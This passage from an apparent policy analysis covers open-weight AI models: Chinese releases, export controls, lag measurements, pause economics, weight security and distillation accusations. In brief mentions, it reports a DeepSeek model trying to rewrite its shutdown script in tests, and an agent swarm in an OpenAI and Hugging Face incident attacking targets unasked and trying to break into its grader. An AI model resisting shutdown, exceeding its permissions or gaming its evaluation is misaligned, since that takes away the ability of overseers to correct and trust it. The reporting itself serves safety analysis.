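| Anthropic, Meta, xAI | United States | None near the frontier | No |

Beyond these companies, China has more developers of strong open-weight models than any other country. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models, including Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan. In a public ranking of open-weight chat models in December 2025, 23 of the top 25 came from China. The other two were Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b. Developers can easily game such rankings, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference.

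### Why Chinese companies publish

According to Interconnects, Chinese companies began publishing weights mainly because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from developers around San Francisco. Meinhardt and colleagues add that publishing earns researchers credibility, and that one company's success puts pressure on the next. Baidu's chief executive had prominently defended closed models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

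A shortage of chips makes publishing a model's weights more attractive. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access.

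Other publishers make money in different ways. Alibaba hopes Qwen users will buy its cloud services, while DeepSeek has installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how profitable these strategies will be. If the strategies earn too little, companies may stop releasing the weights of their best models even without a treaty.

Chinese state policy also favours openness. The country's 2017 AI plan promoted open source, and its diplomats present shared models as an alternative to American export controls. But Meinhardt and colleagues found that the government mostly created favourable conditions and did not directly subsidise open-weight developers. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support.

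On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Interconnects took the speech as a commitment to open models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi turned next to risk, security and control, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not settled how to balance them.

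Webster's reading fits later events better. He also argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it must have considered the risks of models such as K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests would be more likely to change it.

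The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, attributes 75% of Beijing's permissiveness to blindness about the risks and most of the rest to the chip shortage. The percentage is a guess, and OpenAI competes with Chinese AI companies. Better evidence of danger might change the mind of a government that underestimates the risks, but it would not ease Moonshot's chip shortage.

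### Signs of tightening in China

Beijing was considering limits before Xi's speech. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had held talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through apps or APIs. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI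 models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

The draft would not ban open weights. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and promised simpler licensing for open-source releases. But companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, which gives officials a chance to object before a release. The following week, an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models and license them abroad.

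The releases have continued. In November, the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, calling it the world's largest open-source model.

On December 3 DeepSeek set conditions for its own releases. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

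- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without the filters on its own servers and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish it only with documented evidence that it stays safely below the company's red lines.

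Testing without filters is a sensible requirement. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The policy also has weaknesses, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, sets no numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the most capable models.

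The first two tiers also create a weakest-link problem within DeepSeek's own rules. If its next model beats every open-weight model in biology, that model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and the extra conditions no longer apply. China's draft controls have a similar effect because they exempt technology that is already public, as the Biden administration's rule on weights did. Each exemption makes sense alone, but together they let the least cautious developer loosen the rules for everyone else.

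A pause by the leading closed developers would partly counteract this. Their models would stop improving, so DeepSeek's next model would be more likely to reach L3, where its conditions are strictest.

### Releases from America and Europe

OpenAI and Google publish families of smaller models while selling access to their best ones. This approach can win over developers without giving away the company's main product. Thinking Machines has less to protect and published its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Interconnects described it as strong but not at K3's level. Mistral is the only European company in the table.

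Chan told Scientific American that American companies risk losing influence if Chinese models become the easiest to adopt. Each strong Chinese release strengthens this argument for publishing more.

US officials have considered sanctions and bans on Chinese models, and Ball also expects softer pressure, such as warnings from the Federal Reserve about hidden backdoors. These measures might reduce what Chinese developers gain from publishing model weights, but they would not stop anyone from downloading the files.

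### How many parties an agreement needs

The best reply to the weakest-link argument is that few developers can afford to train a near-frontier model. In July, the top eight developers were all under American or Chinese jurisdiction, and an agreement that also included France would cover Mistral. A country with no developer able to train such a model cannot defeat a ban on publishing weights, so the agreement does not need its consent.

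Requiring universal consent would create another version of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse applies equally when any one member can block an action. If 20 countries must all ratify a treaty and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is 88%.

An agreement among a few states has a similar problem. National law can bind every developer in a country, but the government most favourable to publishing then decides for everyone. If two governments each have an independent 10% chance of allowing a release, the chance that at least one does is 19%, compared with 65% for ten companies with the same individual odds. The real odds depend on what each government wants.

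The group of capable developers is also growing. Moonshot has only about 300 employees and has raised far less money than its American rivals. If the computing needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a training run like Llama 3.1's would need about 66 H100s after a five-year pause, instead of 16,000. The agreement would then need more members or much stricter control of chips.

Members might also need the cooperation of countries that only host data centres. According to The Decoder, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

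### What could bind them

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a promising model for dealing with holdouts. It barred members from trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost its customers and suppliers. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the economist Scott Barrett argues that the Paris Agreement fails to deal with free riders. He thinks a climate deal with India would have needed both an offer of money and a penalty for refusing.

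Weights are harder to stop at a border than chemicals, so a coalition could instead target the income of the developer that releases them, by forbidding companies in member countries to host its models, buy its services or invest in it. This could hurt a company like Moonshot, which earns money from API access and subscriptions. It would work less well against a developer that publishes for prestige or has a government willing to cover its losses. The United States could not apply this pressure alone, because customers elsewhere could keep paying.

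Liability could also reduce the gain from publishing, by making developers pay for harm that their released models cause. That might deter Google or Meta, which have plenty to lose. A company with 300 employees could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, and an American court would struggle to collect from a developer with no assets in the United States. Victims would also have to prove which model an attacker had used. The White House has considered placing some liability on American companies that host Chinese models, but that would deter the hosts more than the developers.

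Access to chips could be a stronger incentive for Chinese companies. The United States could allow the sale or rental of more chips to developers that agreed not to publish models above a certain capability. If chip shortages are one reason these companies publish their models, more chips would let them serve customers themselves and lose less by withholding the models.

The obvious danger is that recipients would use the chips to train stronger models. To prevent this, governments would need to restrict the chips to inference, using monitoring methods that are still under development. The offer also loses value as China makes better chips. On the same day that TechNode published *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it reported that MiniMax's new M4 model supports Chinese chips.

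An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover the most important developers directly. Besides the incident hotline, the two governments agreed at their September summit to hold talks on AI. Wu (2026) writes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to discuss risks and benefits but do not mention limits on publishing models.

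China and the United States may share enough concerns for a narrow deal. China's draft controls single out systems that write malicious software, and the United States suspended Anthropic's models in June over their hacking abilities. Each government might conclude that a published model with such abilities would threaten its power grid or banks more than it would help its companies. In the terms used earlier, B would then exceed g, and each would mainly need assurance that the other was holding back.

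That assurance is easier to provide for publishing than for training. A training run can be kept secret for months, but a company that wants the public to use its model has to announce it. However, the other government finds out only after people have started downloading the files, so the two countries would have to check models before release. China's registration requirement could become such a check. The voluntary White House accord does not cover the release of weights.

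## Whether the leading developers can afford to stop while others catch up

If a leading developer stopped training while others continued, the length of its lead would determine how long it stayed ahead. Measurements of the lead over open-weight models range from about two to ten months. A developer with a ten-month lead would still be ahead after a six-month pause, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken well before the pause ended.

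### How people measure the lag

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on hacking alone. It uses two kinds of test. In the first, models get five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The second is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and on this GLM-5.2 only matched a model from the previous November. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations.

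The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines several subjects into one score. It borrows a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. After fitting these values, CAISI (2026) looked for the date when American models reached the capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for GLM-5.2 and added a separate score for hacking.

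For each day in a period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag is four months if a statistical near-tie counts as catching up, and six if the open-weight model must score higher. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's scoring to hacking alone.

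Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. Open models are 4.4 months behind by Mozilla's figures, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. It measures the time between the day a model's weights appeared and the earlier release of the first public closed model with the same score on a general index.

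| Source | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects combined | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four subjects combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 or 6 months |
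| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open models as a group | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General index | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General index | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General index | 175 days |

### Why the answers differ

The measured gap between a model and the frontier depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimated eight. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

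Developers can train towards a test they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones, which fits that explanation.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. For example, V4 Pro and the leading American models all score above 90% on the three mathematics tests in CAISI's assessments, so those tests can no longer distinguish leaders from followers.

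After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the six-to-twelve-month lead American policymakers had relied on might have collapsed. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

Hacking tests gave different results. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 tried to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two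 institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. In a very different subject, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

The measured lag also depends on the date, because it is usually shortest on the day of a release and grows until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither it nor the model it had matched had changed. The average lag is therefore more useful for planning a pause than the lag on a release day.

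Almost all of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that the leading companies may reach a score privately before they sell a model that achieves it. A pause in training would begin from the best private model, so the American lead may be longer than the table shows, though Chinese companies may also have unreleased models.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives one measured example of how long catching up takes. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but offered it only to selected defenders. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had made strong abilities of the same kind available to everyone. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and having the same kind of ability does not make the two models equal. But the five-month gap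 is close to independent estimates of the lag in hacking ability.

A reasonable estimate is that open models trail closed ones by three to eight months in general ability, with no clear trend towards zero. AISI found that the lag in hacking is shrinking, but the average lag measured by Epoch AI rose from three months in the years up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that projection is doubtful because catching up tends to get harder once there is little left to imitate.

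### How much caution a lead can buy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) built a simple model of this situation in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins as long as the result is safe, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

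Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays back as long as s is no higher than Δ / e, and the leader chooses:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity, to 0.4 in either case, cuts that chance to 50%. A lead of 0.8 would let the leader be completely safe.

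Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Publishing weights can bring more developers close to the front and show the leader how close they are. However, the paper's model does not include treaties, so it leaves out how the same information helps states check an agreement.

Real companies compete for more than one prize, and customers and recruits may reward caution. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic asks people who choose it over a competitor to tell that competitor which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he reports that other companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in front, and that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. The equation omits both the rewards for caution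 and rivals' interest in safety practices. These effects weaken the conclusion that a short lead forces recklessness, but they depend on rivals competing for the same recruits, which Moonshot and Anthropic mostly do not.

### How much of the lead a pause would use up

The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Let L be the lead in months, P the length of the pause, and d the share of rivals' progress that depends on copying the leader and stops when the leader stops. Then:

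lead after the pause = L − P × (1 − d)

A developer that is seven months ahead and stops for six months keeps a one-month lead if its rivals advance independently, or a four-month lead if half of their progress depends on copying the leader.

| Lead at the start | Share of rivals' progress from copying | Lead after a six-month pause | Pause after which rivals draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 1 month | 7 months |
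| 7 months | Half | 4 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | None | Rivals are 3 months ahead | 3 months |
| 3 months | Half | None | 6 months |

Uncertainty about the size of the lead therefore matters as much as uncertainty about copying. A government that believed Moonshot's benchmarks would refuse a pause that it could accept if it relied on CAISI's.

The illustration favors the leader by assuming that copying stops on the day the pause begins. A follower seven months behind would still have seven months of the leader's released work to learn from, so it might advance at full speed until it caught up and only then get stuck. In that case, a six-month pause would shrink the lead by six months even if the follower only copied. Dependence would still matter in a longer pause, because a follower that only copied could catch up but never move ahead. To keep four months of its lead, the leader would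 also have to stop rivals from learning from the models it already sells.

In another respect the illustration is too harsh, because it assumes that rivals need only a month to match a month of the leader's progress. Amodei attributes much of the recent acceleration to AI's growing role in building its successors. A follower has weaker models to help it, so it may need longer than the leader did to make the same progress. Open weights reduce this disadvantage, since any laboratory with enough hardware can use the best published model in its research.

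### How far rivals depend on the leaders

No leading developer has ever stopped, so the evidence is indirect. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, takes Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese laboratories can do more than follow. He thinks distillation made at most a relatively small contribution. K3's design combines Moonshot's own work with ideas from late-2024 papers, which academics did much to develop. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but they have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves a larger share of it for training.

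K3's weakness at hacking may support the opposite conclusion. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for attack code, leaving an imitator little to copy. But a company that had concentrated on ordinary programming would show the same weakness. Z.ai had also released the much stronger GLM-5.3 by late August, so whatever held K3 back did not hold back every Chinese developer.

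Open-weight developers have stayed a few months behind the leaders for more than three years, through large changes in methods and with much less money. This suggests that they depend on the leaders to some extent, since independent developers would probably sometimes fall a year behind or take the lead. However, they may instead be following the same published research as everyone else, in which case a pause by the leaders would slow them only if the research stopped too.

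Lambert describes how followers can depend on leaders even without access to their models' outputs. The American laboratories spend heavily on finding major advances, while the Chinese ones concentrate on catching up, which costs less. A follower that knows a reasoning model or a coding agent is possible can skip most of the failed attempts. If the leaders stopped, the follower would lose this advantage as it neared the frontier and would have to fund its own failed attempts. This is a better reason than distillation to expect rivals to slow down in a long pause, though it gives little protection in a short one.

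### What publishing adds to the competition

A Chinese model would narrow the American lead by the same amount whether or not its weights were published. The lag figures in the table measure open-weight models because anyone can test them. For assessing a pause, they are mainly a minimum estimate of how far China's developers have come.

Publishing a model's weights also lets other developers follow the leaders more closely. A laboratory a year behind the frontier can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and, the same day, have a model that is three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed the frontier by about six months on December 3, so many American companies could improve their position by using the Chinese model. However, a newcomer without a large computing cluster can compete for customers but can't compete to develop the most advanced models.

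Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders in July, both keep their strongest models closed. If either stopped alone, the other would take its customers long before Moonshot could, so the open-weight lag is also the wrong measure of how long a single American company could pause before losing customers. Open-weight and foreign developers would be the main rivals only if a pause bound all the American companies.

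### Positions on slowing down

Amodei writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now thinks companies should slow down, for two reasons. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets without being asked to and tried to break into the system that graded its work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

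His September essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of development, and the United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. He argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if used well, and that America could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead.

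A lead of three to eight months is not enough by itself for a pause of a year or two. The remaining time would have to come from chip controls that slow China down or from an agreement that China keeps.

The November essay rejects a pause and turns the plan into principles for legislation. Amodei gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

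Lifland, replying for the AI Futures Project, estimates how much the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's speed limit would slow AI down. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while research continued would add only two or three days of delay. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they show that how much of its lead a developer loses by stopping depends on what it stops, and that it loses very little if it halts training but continues research.

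Whether a slowdown would give China the lead, as critics argue, depends largely on how long the delay lasts. A delay of two to four weeks is small compared with even a three-month lead. Two months would use up most of that lead, and five months would exceed it, unless Chinese companies accepted the same rule or progressed more slowly than their recent record suggests.

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate very hard. If China were still determined to race, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as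 they needed to stay ahead.

MIRI expects a pause by the United States alone to gain about six months, roughly what the measured lag would allow. Pausing early would therefore use up a lead that negotiators might have bargained with. If talks took longer than six months, the lead would be gone before they reached the hardest part. But a leader that keeps accelerating gives its rival little reason to believe that it wants to slow down.

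The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland depends more on how much time safety research needs than on China. The leading developers can probably stop on their own if the research needs only a few extra months, but not if it needs a decade, whether or not their rivals publish weights.

### Whether open models slow the frontier

Dean Ball of OpenAI has argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". A company that spends billions on a frontier model has to earn the money back while the model is still better than the alternatives. If a nearly equal model is available for little more than the cost of running it, customers will not pay much more for the frontier model. Investors then expect lower returns and put less money into the next model.

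In Interconnects, Lambert agrees with Ball that strong open models will leave the closed laboratories with less profit to reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money, which will delay the most transformative systems. But he disagrees with Ball's emphasis. He considers the effect good for society because it gives people more time to solve hard problems and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. He adds that open models speed up the spread of AI through the economy by lowering its price and letting each business adapt a model to its own work. He does not expect the lost profit to keep OpenAI or Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

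Customers appear to be switching to open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. Developers there are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses. Cloutier and colleagues found that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

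On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. But Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion, so cheaper competitors had not yet stopped the leaders from earning a great deal.

If Ball is right, open weights already slow AI development somewhat, as pacing is meant to, without a treaty, because lower profits leave the leading companies less money for training. But open weights also make it harder for the leaders to pause alone. A company that can charge a premium only while it is ahead would lose that premium a few months into a pause, even if no rival ever overtook it. An agreement that also stopped the open-weight developers would preserve the leaders' advantage in quality, and with it their income. The leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a global pause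 to one of their own.

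## Whether theft and distillation would spread capability anyway

An agreement that ended open releases would still leave closed models exposed to theft and imitation, and supporters of open weights base their strongest reply on this. A ban gives up the benefits of openness described earlier, such as models for researchers to study. That loss is justified only if the ban keeps dangerous capabilities away from someone, and it can't do so if those capabilities leak out of the closed laboratories within months.

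Interconnects argues that a ban would only slightly delay open models with dangerous capabilities, and might meanwhile persuade governments that they no longer needed to prepare. Under a ban, American companies would use closed models with limits on hacking tasks, while attackers abroad could probe their defences with strong Chinese models.

Theft and distillation may spread capability less than an open release does, though both arguments assume the effect is roughly the same. A stolen model may reach only one government, and a distilled model may lack the abilities that make the original dangerous.

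### How well developers protect their weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels (SL).

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the company's own insiders |
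| SL4 | The leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

The top states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful get the highest priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

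Companies do not publish their security levels (SLs), but *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. On either estimate, a capable state could probably steal a leading closed model if it tried hard enough.

The companies have promised little more. Anthropic once planned to protect its future models against theft by states. In February 2026 it kept its existing protections but turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers but does not promise to reach SL4 alone. Google DeepMind's plans went up to SL4 only for AI that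 could fully automate AI research, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes prototypes that a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is building for the highest level.

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The first was Meta's LLaMA, and the second was a Mistral model close to GPT-4's level, which an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked in January 2024. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had given the weights to outsiders.

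In two reported security failures at leading companies, intruders gained information or access but not weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its restricted launch. Anthropic could shut that group out, but it could not have stopped the group from using a copy of the weights.

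None of these is a confirmed theft of weights by a government. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because many of RAND's national security interviewees said the public never learns of most operations by well-resourced states.

Frontier models are so large that defenders can slow theft by limiting connection speeds. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 12 hours at one gigabit per second, but 52 days if hardware limits the connection to 10 megabits per second. RAND suggests developing physical limits of this kind, although its experts disagreed about whether they would work and how much they would disrupt legitimate use.

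A successful thief has the complete model and needs only its architecture and enough chips to run it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. A government that stole a model for its army or intelligence services would also have good reason to keep the theft secret. A stolen model would therefore probably not spread beyond the thief.

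### What distillation copies

Distillation gives the copier answers, not weights. The simplest form trains the new model, called the student, to reproduce the text that the stronger model, the teacher, wrote. If x is a question and y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce:

loss = −Σ log p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

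Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The student therefore learns most where it would have written something different.

An open-weight model is easier to distil than a closed model of the same strength. A model gives a probability to every token it might write next, but its answer shows only the token it chose. Someone who holds the weights can read all these probabilities, which contain more information than the answer alone, and can ask unlimited questions because no provider can close their account.

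Anyone distilling a model also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. Distillation does not transfer the teacher model's design, its training code or the classifiers that screen requests to it. It also transfers little of any ability the teacher refuses to demonstrate.

However, a teacher model can also grade the student's answers, and those grades can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way learns from its own attempts, so it is not limited to the teacher's wording and may in principle surpass the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for this purpose.

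### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, agents, use of tools and computer vision |
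| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and use of tools |

OpenAI made a similar accusation early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April the White House followed with a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that the campaigns relied on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

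The broadest accusation came in September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Alibaba, for example, allegedly used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' software engineering and customer service dialogue. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

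The Chinese embassy had dismissed the White House's April claim as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After Anthropic's disclosure, Fortune (2026) also reported a dispute about where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method and says leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors who use false accounts and break its terms of service. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

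The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Both came out more than six months after DeepSeek first released those models, so they cannot have been sources for the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 during 2025.

The advisory also alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5, and the export order made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 of those days, so Moonshot had at most 19 days to collect answers from it. That is enough time to improve the last stages of post-training, but hardly enough to shape the pre-training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

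### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

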